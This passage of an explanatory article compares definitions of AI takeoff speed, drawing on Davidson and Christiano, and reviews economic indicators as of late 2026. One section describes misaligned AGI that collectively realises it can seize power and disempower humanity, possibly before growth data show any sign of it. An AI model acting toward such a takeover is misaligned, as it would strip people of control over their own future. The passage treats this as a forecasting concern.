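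Davidson weakly expects regulation to delay the use of AI if people succeed in making AGI safe. He guesses that the share of tasks AI can do will take about three years to rise from 20% to more than 95%, while the share it is actually used for will take about ten years. He expects workers and organisations that AI is about to replace to try to block it. He also expects people to be wary of letting AI make important decisions, even with strong evidence that it is safe. His example is the resistance to letting AI run the government.

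If actual use rises steadily from 20% to 95% over ten years, the same calculation gives growth of about 16% a year for several years, falling to about 10% by the end. Takeoff is then fast by the task-share definition but never finishes by the growth definition, and output never doubles within four years.

The delay could end abruptly. If governments lifted their restrictions when firms had automated half of cognitive tasks, and firms automated the rest within a year, output would grow by almost 90% in that year. Competition between countries makes an abrupt end more likely. Within about five years, a country growing at 20% a year more than doubles in size relative to one growing at 3%, so governments that restrict AI would come under heavy pressure to stop. Davidson adds that superhuman AI might help remove the barriers, for instance by honestly persuading regulators to let it cure diseases.

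**AI used mainly inside AI laboratories.** A laboratory with a very capable model can sell access to it or use it to develop a better one. Davidson thinks laboratories that expect to automate their own research may choose the second. They would then have no reason to sell AI widely until improvements slowed, perhaps after it was already superhuman.

Suppose the rest of the economy uses AI for only 4% of cognitive tasks until AI can do all of them. If laboratories then release their systems and firms adopt them within a year, output nearly quadruples in that year. Growth rises from about 3% to far above 20% almost at once, without output first doubling over four years. Takeoff lasts up to three years by the task-share definition but is practically instantaneous by the growth definition.

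AI research is a small enough part of the economy for this to be possible. According to a comment under *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, evidently by Christiano, AI progress would start to speed up significantly when AI did as much work as millions of people, rather than billions, if half of all AI work went into improving AI. A few million workers are about 0.1% of the world's workforce, so world output would barely have changed by then.

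Complete secrecy seems unlikely, though. Davidson expects even laboratories that focus on research to sell some services, because the income and publicity would attract investment. Other companies might specialise in selling AI to the rest of the economy. Either would make some of the growth happen in earlier years.

Davidson expects the impact of misaligned AGI to take off faster than its capabilities, because human decisions limit what AI does until the AIs collectively realise they can take power and try to.

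He gives about a 15% chance that when AI first becomes able to disempower humanity, it will be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy, not counting its work on AI research. $3 trillion is about 3% of world output, and if AI's contribution rose to that level over three years, world economic growth would reach only about 4% a year. There would then be no sign, under the growth definition, that takeoff had started.

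The task-share definition would give some warning of a loss of control if anyone could measure the share. Davidson expects AI to be able to do more than 60% of cognitive tasks, and probably more than 85%, before it can disempower humanity. On the path above, AI reaches 60% two years after the starting point. But under this definition takeoff doesn't end until AI reaches 100%, and people may have lost control by then.

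A different interval would be more useful for this scenario. *Takeoff speeds report* suggests several, including the time between misaligned AI that blatantly seeks power and AI that would cause an existential catastrophe if misaligned. It cannot forecast these intervals directly, because someone would first have to estimate what share of tasks, growth rate or number of AGIs corresponds to each event.

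### A slow takeoff can look fast

The definitions can disagree even without delays or secrecy. AI's part of the economy can grow steadily and still be too small to affect total output until late. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* therefore says that the curve implied by Christiano's test, in which world output speeds up well before AI takes over, "just doesn't really make sense."

In his apparent reply, Christiano finds it easy to imagine AI adding trillions of dollars a year well before it is superintelligent. He argues that one could list enough possible uses to reach that total, or extrapolate the growth of AI's output for five to ten years. He guessed that this output was then in the billions and growing two- to fourfold each year. If it tripled each year, $5 billion would become $10 trillion in about seven years. He suspects that people find slow takeoff hard to imagine because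 they expect transformative AI in the 2020s, whereas he thought the 2030s more likely.

The two positions are more compatible than they seem. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for people, human output grows by 3% a year, and AI output starts out tiny:

| AI output each year | AI output, relative to human output, when growth reaches 5% | AI output, relative to human output, when growth reaches 20% | Years from 5% to 20% growth | Years for AI output to go from 20% to 100% of human output | Christiano's test |
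|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 2% | 21% | 3.5 | 2.4 | No verdict |
| Triples | 1% | 9% | 2.1 | 1.5 | Slow |
| Quadruples | 0.7% | 6% | 1.6 | 1.2 | Fast |

If AI output triples every year, growth rises from 5% to 20% in about two years. Most people would call that fast, and the original post is right that the economic change would look sudden. The takeoff still counts as slow by Christiano's test, as he says it could.

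The table is also evidence that the two definitions end at different points. When AI output triples or quadruples, growth reaches 20% before AI does a tenth as much work as people. Takeoff under the growth definition is over before AI can replace a fifth of the workforce. Workforce replacement only approximates the task-share definition, because the AI in this example can do every task from the start but doesn't have enough copies to do all the work.

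A commenter simplifies Christiano's argument by supposing that AI output doubles every year and that world output first doubles in a single year in 2033. These assumptions contradict each other, because if AI output only doubles each year and human output grows more slowly, their total can never double in a year. Output would still double over a four-year period, but Christiano's test would never produce a result.

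Christiano expects the real transition to be significantly slower than this simple model implies, partly because people and AI complement each other. One source of this complementarity is that AI has more difficulty with longer tasks, and he thinks there may be a 30% chance that this alone is enough to make takeoff clearly slow. Computers and large training runs are also important inputs to AI research, so doubling the number of researchers would not double progress.

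He also sees reasons takeoff could be faster. Adding AIs brought little economic benefit when he wrote, but he expects it to become at least as beneficial as adding people. AI's economic value could then accelerate even if the computing power behind it grew at a steady rate.

Christiano thinks the biggest question is probably how much revenue AI earns before it becomes transformative. If revenue reaches tens of trillions of dollars a year, he thinks takeoff is very likely to be slow by his test. If it reaches only tens or hundreds of billions, whether takeoff is slow depends on how one values speculative investments in AGI.

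## What do current measurements show under each definition?

Under the growth definition, takeoff had not begun by late 2026. World output was growing by a little over 3% a year, well below the 5% that Davidson uses as the starting point. Progress under the task-share definition is much harder to judge because nobody measures the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate. The closest substitutes each capture part of that share, and they give very different impressions.

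### World and US growth

In October 2026, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast that the world economy would grow by 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, after growing by 3.5% in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). The IMF expected the United States to grow by 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027.

Growth in a single quarter can look much more dramatic. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that the American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% from July to September, up from 2.2% in the previous quarter. An annual rate shows how much the economy would grow if one quarter's pace lasted all year. Over the three months, the economy grew by 1.1%, according to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026). The annual rate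 over the two quarters together was about 3.2%.

The Bureau's first estimate for the same quarter was 3.4%. The Rio Times reports that software led the upward revision to investment, mainly because government statisticians had revised their figures for software prices. Real investment is spending adjusted for price changes, so the same spending counts as more software if prices turn out to be lower. The objection that growth figures depend on price indices therefore already matters in practice, most of all for products like software, which AI is likely to affect first.

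The war in the Middle East, which has kept oil above $100 a barrel, also makes recent growth hard to interpret. An IMF official told Reuters that world growth would have fallen to 2.5% in 2026 if countries and companies had not drawn down reserves, found other suppliers and cut demand. A shock of that size could easily hide a small boost from AI. Recovery from the war could also resemble takeoff in some places. The IMF expects Iraq's economy to shrink by 16% in 2026, and it would then have to grow by 19% to return to its old size. Davidson's definition excludes such rebounds.

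Spending on AI also raises growth, because data centres and chips add to output when companies build them, before the AI they run has done any work. The IMF attributes the slight improvement in its forecast largely to this investment, with the biggest benefits going to countries that build AI platforms or supply the hardware. The US gets less of a boost than its spending suggests because it imports so much of the equipment. A building boom could raise growth for several years even if the finished systems disappoint, so a rise in growth during the boom would be weaker evidence of takeoff than the same rise after it.

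### The Takeoff Tracker

The Takeoff Tracker, introduced in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), is the most systematic attempt to look for takeoff in economic data. It follows 12 American data series for signs of explosive growth driven by AI. The lab has in mind an economy where machines replace labour well enough that building more of them can drive growth without more workers.

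The idea goes back to a 2021 paper by the economist William Nordhaus, who asked whether an "economic singularity" was approaching and concluded that it was not near. He proposed six signs to look for:

1. Machines and other capital substitute easily for labour.
2. Productivity growth rises.
3. Capital's share of income rises.
4. Capital rises relative to output, perhaps at an accelerating rate.
5. Information technology makes up a rising share of capital.
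6. More productivity growth escapes the standard accounts.

The lab uses the second, third and fifth. It leaves out substitutability and unrecorded productivity because regular, reliable estimates are hard to get. It omits the ratio of capital to output because either a rise or a fall could be a sign of takeoff. The ratio could rise early on, when firms have bought a lot of equipment but automation isn't yet extensive enough to raise output much, and would probably fall later, when each machine produces more.

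The lab added other series, including energy use and interest rates. By July 2026 it had renamed the project the Transformation Tracker, and Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) gives these results:

| Indicator | Evidence | What the series shows |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral | Around its historical average |
| Total factor productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
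| Labour productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of spending on electronics, including suppliers | Neutral | Flat or slightly falling |
| The highest such share in any industry | Neutral | Flat, below its earlier peak |
| Primary energy consumption | Neutral | Growth near its average |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Mild | Elevated |
| Computing and other information equipment, as a share of all equipment | Mild | Back to levels of the early 2000s |
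| Software, as a share of software and research | Mild | Rising since the pandemic |
| Electricity generation | Mild | Growth slightly above average |
| Capital's share of income | Strong | Long upward trend continues |
| Software and research, as a share of business assets | Strong | Long upward trend continues |

That makes six neutral indicators, four mild and two strong, compared with seven, three and two in the June edition. Only the interest rate changed category, and the lab described it the same way in both editions, so it had probably just crossed the boundary between neutral and mild. The lab saw no decisive evidence of takeoff in either edition.

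The labels depend heavily on how the lab defines normal. The lab fits a straight-line trend to each series, typically from 1997 to 2019, allowing for unusually high or low values to persist for a while. It then simulates many possible later paths, all centred on the trend's 2010 value, as though the trend had gone flat that year, and compares the latest one-year average with them. A value at or above the 95th percentile of the simulations is strong evidence of takeoff, and one from the 80th up to the 95th is mild evidence. A value at or below the 20th percentile is evidence against takeoff, and anything between the 20th and 80th is neutral.

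Because the simulations hold the trend flat after 2010, a series can reach the top category just by continuing its earlier trend. Suppose capital's share of income was 35% in 2010 and has risen by 0.2 percentage points a year for decades. By 2026 it is just over 38%. If few simulated paths get that high, the lab reports strong evidence, even though the share has been rising at the same rate since long before modern AI.

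The lab chose this method because it regards a persistent trend as evidence in itself. That makes sense if AI is the latest stage in a long process of automation, as Jones and Tonetti's history suggests. But both strong results are long-running trends, so they are poor evidence that AI has started anything new.

Six of the tracker's 12 series fall in the mild or strong positive categories, more than twice as many as chance would produce. If all 12 had really stayed at their 2010 levels, about a fifth of them, two or three, would still land in those categories. However, three of the six concern software or computing equipment and would tend to rise together, and an old trend is enough to explain at least two of the six.

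The two neutral results, on capital's share of spending along the supply chain, may be the most informative. For example, a $100 device might cost its maker $30 in wages, $20 for the use of machines and $50 in parts, and the parts supplier might pay 60% of its income to workers and 40% to the owners of its machines. Capital would receive $20 directly and another $20 through the supplier, or 40% of the price. If this share reached 100% in some industry, machines would make its products, the parts and the tools to make the parts, with no paid human work anywhere in the chain. Explosive growth needs a loop of roughly this kind, and the data show no movement towards one, even in electronics.

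Of the 12 indicators, only output growth is used in the growth definitions, and it covers one country rather than the world. The other 11 mainly help to judge whether a rise in output would last.

### Productivity and labour's share

More recent American figures are consistent with this. Output per hour outside farming rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that productivity has grown by an average of 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5% between 2007 and 2019.

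That improvement of 0.7 percentage points a year has added about 5% to output per hour since 2019. AI can't have caused all of that gain, because the period begins three years before ChatGPT came out. Even if it had, the gain would be only about what Davidson's method gives for automating 10% of cognitive tasks.

Labour's share of output has fallen to 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The fall is consistent with machines taking over work, but also with companies simply keeping more of their income as profit, and the figure can't separate the two.

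### Substitutes for the task share

Mitchel, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, asked whether anyone had estimated the current task share. Someone replied that the default settings of Davidson's model put it at a negligible level at the time and at 1% around 2029. These figures were forecasts based on assumptions about computing power, and nobody had checked them against what AI could do. Davidson himself found it plausible that GPT-4 could reach 10% with some work, which is far above the model's figures.

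Tests of AI on paid work come closest to a direct measurement. OpenAI's GDPval uses pieces of professional work, such as legal briefs and nursing care plans, from 44 occupations. Experts in each occupation compare the AI's version with a professional's without knowing which is which. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses complete freelance projects, such as designing a building or making an animation, and measures how often a client would accept the AI's result.

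In two tests published within weeks of each other in autumn 2025, the best system on GDPval did at least as well as the professional on nearly half the tasks, while the best on the Remote Labor Index completed 2.5% of the projects. Much more capable systems have appeared since, so these results are a poor guide to AI in late 2026. But they show how strongly the measured share depends on the size of the task. GDPval supplies the instructions and files, whereas a worker in an actual job has to find out what is needed, which is often the harder part.

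Other measures track AI use. The Anthropic Economic Index classifies what people do with Claude by occupation and separates automation, where the user hands over a whole task, from augmentation, where the user and the AI work on it together. Surveys of firms, including one by the US Census Bureau, record whether a business uses AI at all. The surveys collected by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab show widespread use among firms, most of all in the United States. Individual use has generally risen too, although some recent workplace surveys show a decline.

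| Measure | What it counts | What it lacks as a measure of the task share |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Professional tasks on which AI does as well as an expert | Whole jobs, the work of adapting a firm to AI, and the number of copies available |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects that AI completes acceptably | Work done inside organisations, physical jobs that involve thinking, and the number of copies |
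| Anthropic Economic Index | Tasks people give to Claude | Tasks AI could do but nobody gives it, other companies' AI, and weights for pay |
| Surveys of firms | Businesses that use AI | How much of the work AI does, and how much more it could do |

The gap is especially wide for surveys of firms. If every firm has 50 workers and one of them uses AI for half the day, all the firms have adopted AI, but AI is involved in only 1% of working time.

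The surveys are more useful for showing what firms expect. Over the next three years, firms expect to increase their use of every kind of AI they were asked about except text generation by language models. The expected increases are relatively large for robots and self-driving vehicles. If the firms are right, much of the growth in adoption will involve physical work, which the task-share definition only partly covers.

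None of these measures accounts for whether there are enough chips to replace everyone who does a task. A perfect score on GDPval would therefore show that AI could readily perform the tasks, but not that it could readily automate them.

### Signs of replacement in employment

If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, employment should fall in the occupations most exposed to it. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks this with payroll records from 25,000 American firms, which employed 4.6 million workers in identified occupations when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The lab sorts more than 730 occupations into groups by how much of their work language models could help with, and follows employment in each group.

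Across all ages, employment has grown modestly slower in the occupations most exposed to AI (1.1% a year) than in the least exposed (2.0%). Among workers aged 22 to 25, it has fallen by 3.8% a year in the most exposed occupations and grown by 2.0% in the least exposed. From November 2022 to April 2026, the rates for these younger workers compound to a gap of about 18%.

This is a large effect on a small group. Workers of that age made up 7.4% of the sample, and the most exposed occupations made up 38%. If young workers were spread across occupations like everyone else, the missing jobs would be about half a percent of employment, and less when weighted by pay, since young workers earn less than average.

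The lab also finds that young people's employment has done worse in occupations where people use Claude mainly for automation, but no clear pattern for augmentation. This is roughly what one would expect under the task-share definition, because only automation replaces the worker.

Economists dispute how much of this AI has caused. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar pattern by age in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether firms encouraged their staff to use AI. Lambert and Schindler also found fewer junior hires in exposed jobs, but think remote work can explain the decline. Tucker found that some of the trends may predate ChatGPT. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, however, found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with firms that did not, which is harder to attribute to remote work or the wider economy.

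Employment would be an imperfect guide to automation even if economists agreed. Firms can keep staff whose tasks AI could do, and lower prices can attract enough new customers to keep everyone busy. The lab notes that its measure of exposure ignores this added demand.

### Converting revenue into tasks

Davidson estimates that automating 1% of cognitive tasks is worth about $500 billion a year, which can be used to convert AI revenue into a share of tasks. Every $50 billion of annual revenue at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic corresponds to 0.1% of cognitive tasks. If the two companies together earned $500 billion a year, that would correspond to 1%, a twentieth of Davidson's 20% starting point.

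But revenue probably understates what AI contributes, perhaps by a lot. Suppose a firm pays $200 a month for an AI that takes over bookkeeping that used to cost $5,000. Davidson would count $5,000 of work, while the AI company would record only $200 in revenue. If that ratio were typical, a revenue-based estimate of 0.2% of tasks would become 5%. Competition also pushes prices down, so revenue from a given task can fall while AI gets better at it. And when a laboratory uses its own models for research, it records no sale.

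AI revenue can also overstate automation. Part of it comes from helping people with work they still do themselves, which isn't automation. Adding up companies' revenues can also count the same money twice. If a software company charges its customers $100 and pays $60 of that to the AI model's developer, their combined revenue is $160 for a service that cost customers $100. These errors are probably smaller than the gap between what AI costs and the wages it could save, though nobody has good data on that gap.

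The revenue figures are also uncertain. AI companies and journalists usually quote a run rate, which is the latest month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year. If a company's sales triple steadily over a year, a run rate based on the latest month is about 57% higher than its actual revenue for those 12 months, and one based on the latest quarter is about 44% higher. A promotion or one large contract in that month or quarter can distort the run rate further. Private companies don't have to publish audited accounts, so outsiders often can't check the figures.

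### Automated work inside AI laboratories

The laboratories report much higher percentages. Anthropic reports that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026. The 20% starting point uses a different measure, so this figure does not show that AI has passed it.

It describes one kind of work at one company, and that work has very little weight in Davidson's measure. Frontier AI companies employ roughly 10,000 people. Even if each earned $1 million a year, their combined pay would be $10 billion, or 0.02% of the roughly $50 trillion that workers earn worldwide. Fully automating their jobs would by itself barely change the task share, but AI that could do those jobs could also do similar work elsewhere.

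An AI that leads a piece of work may still be unable to do it without people. In Cotra's terms, an AI could lead a quarter of the research at a laboratory, and the research could still stop if all the staff went home. The company is also reporting on its use of its own product, and there is no outside standard for what counts as leading.

Davidson guessed that AI might be able to do 40% or 50% of AI research tasks by the time it can do 20% of tasks in the wider economy. Applying that ratio to Anthropic's 26% would put the wider share at between 10% and 13%. This shouldn't be taken seriously as an estimate, because Davidson was guessing what AI could do, while Anthropic's figure is about who leads its projects. The 26% figure matters more as a sign that, if AI is speeding up AI research, the share of tasks it can do elsewhere may rise quickly.

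### What forecasters and investors expect

The IMF's scenarios give some idea of how mainstream economists think AI could affect growth in the next few years. If firms adopt AI faster than expected and investment accelerates, the IMF thinks world output could be 0.6% higher by 2029, which would add 0.2 percentage points to annual growth over three years. The extra output would be worth about $600 billion a year, which by Davidson's yardstick is the value of automating just over 1% of cognitive tasks.

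The IMF's bad scenario has a larger effect on output than its good one. If the hoped-for productivity gains don't appear and investment and share prices fall sharply, world output could be 1.1% lower by 2028. The IMF therefore sees AI as a serious near-term economic risk, mostly because of the money already committed to it. None of its scenarios includes explosive growth.

These scenarios concern adoption and investment, so we can't tell from them how fast the IMF would expect the economy to grow if AI could do all cognitive work. A low growth forecast can mean that the forecaster doubts AI will become that capable, or expects it to but thinks bottlenecks will hold growth back.

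Surveys can separate these two views only by asking the same people about both, preferably by asking what growth they would expect if AI reached a stated level by a stated date. Separate questions can hide a strong belief that AI would raise growth. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 10% chance by 2035, and expect growth of 20% a year if it arrives and 3% if it doesn't. Her median growth forecast would be 3%, the same as if she thought AGI would make no difference. Her average forecast would be 4.7%, so a survey that reported averages would reveal part of the disagreement.

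Interest rates offer another way to find out what people expect, and one where they have money at stake. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has less reason to save now, and will lend only at a higher rate. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab includes the ten-year real interest rate in its tracker for this reason, citing work by Chow and colleagues. A common textbook formula is

$$\text{real interest rate} \approx \text{impatience} + \theta \times \text{expected growth in consumption}$$

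where θ measures how much people dislike having far more to spend in some years than in others. If θ is 1, each extra percentage point of expected growth raises the real interest rate by one point. Investors who were sure of five more years of 3% growth followed by five years at 20% would expect an average of 11.5%, and ten-year rates would be about 8.5 points higher than if they expected 3% throughout. If they gave that path a one-in-ten chance, rates would be a little under one point higher.

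The lab describes current rates as elevated but not decisively outside their historical range. Such rates are hard to reconcile with a general belief among investors that 20% growth will arrive within the decade, but they would be consistent with investors giving it a small probability. Investors may also not expect it at all, since government borrowing can raise rates too. The IMF names heavy public debt as a reason rates may go higher.

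Low interest rates wouldn't necessarily mean that investors doubt AI's capabilities. Investors might expect AI to do most cognitive work and the gains to go to a few owners. Most savers would then have little reason to save less. In the June edition of Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell, who works on the tracker, writes that some technologists predict machines will soon do essentially everything people can. But he writes that there is still little evidence of rapid automation in economy-wide data.
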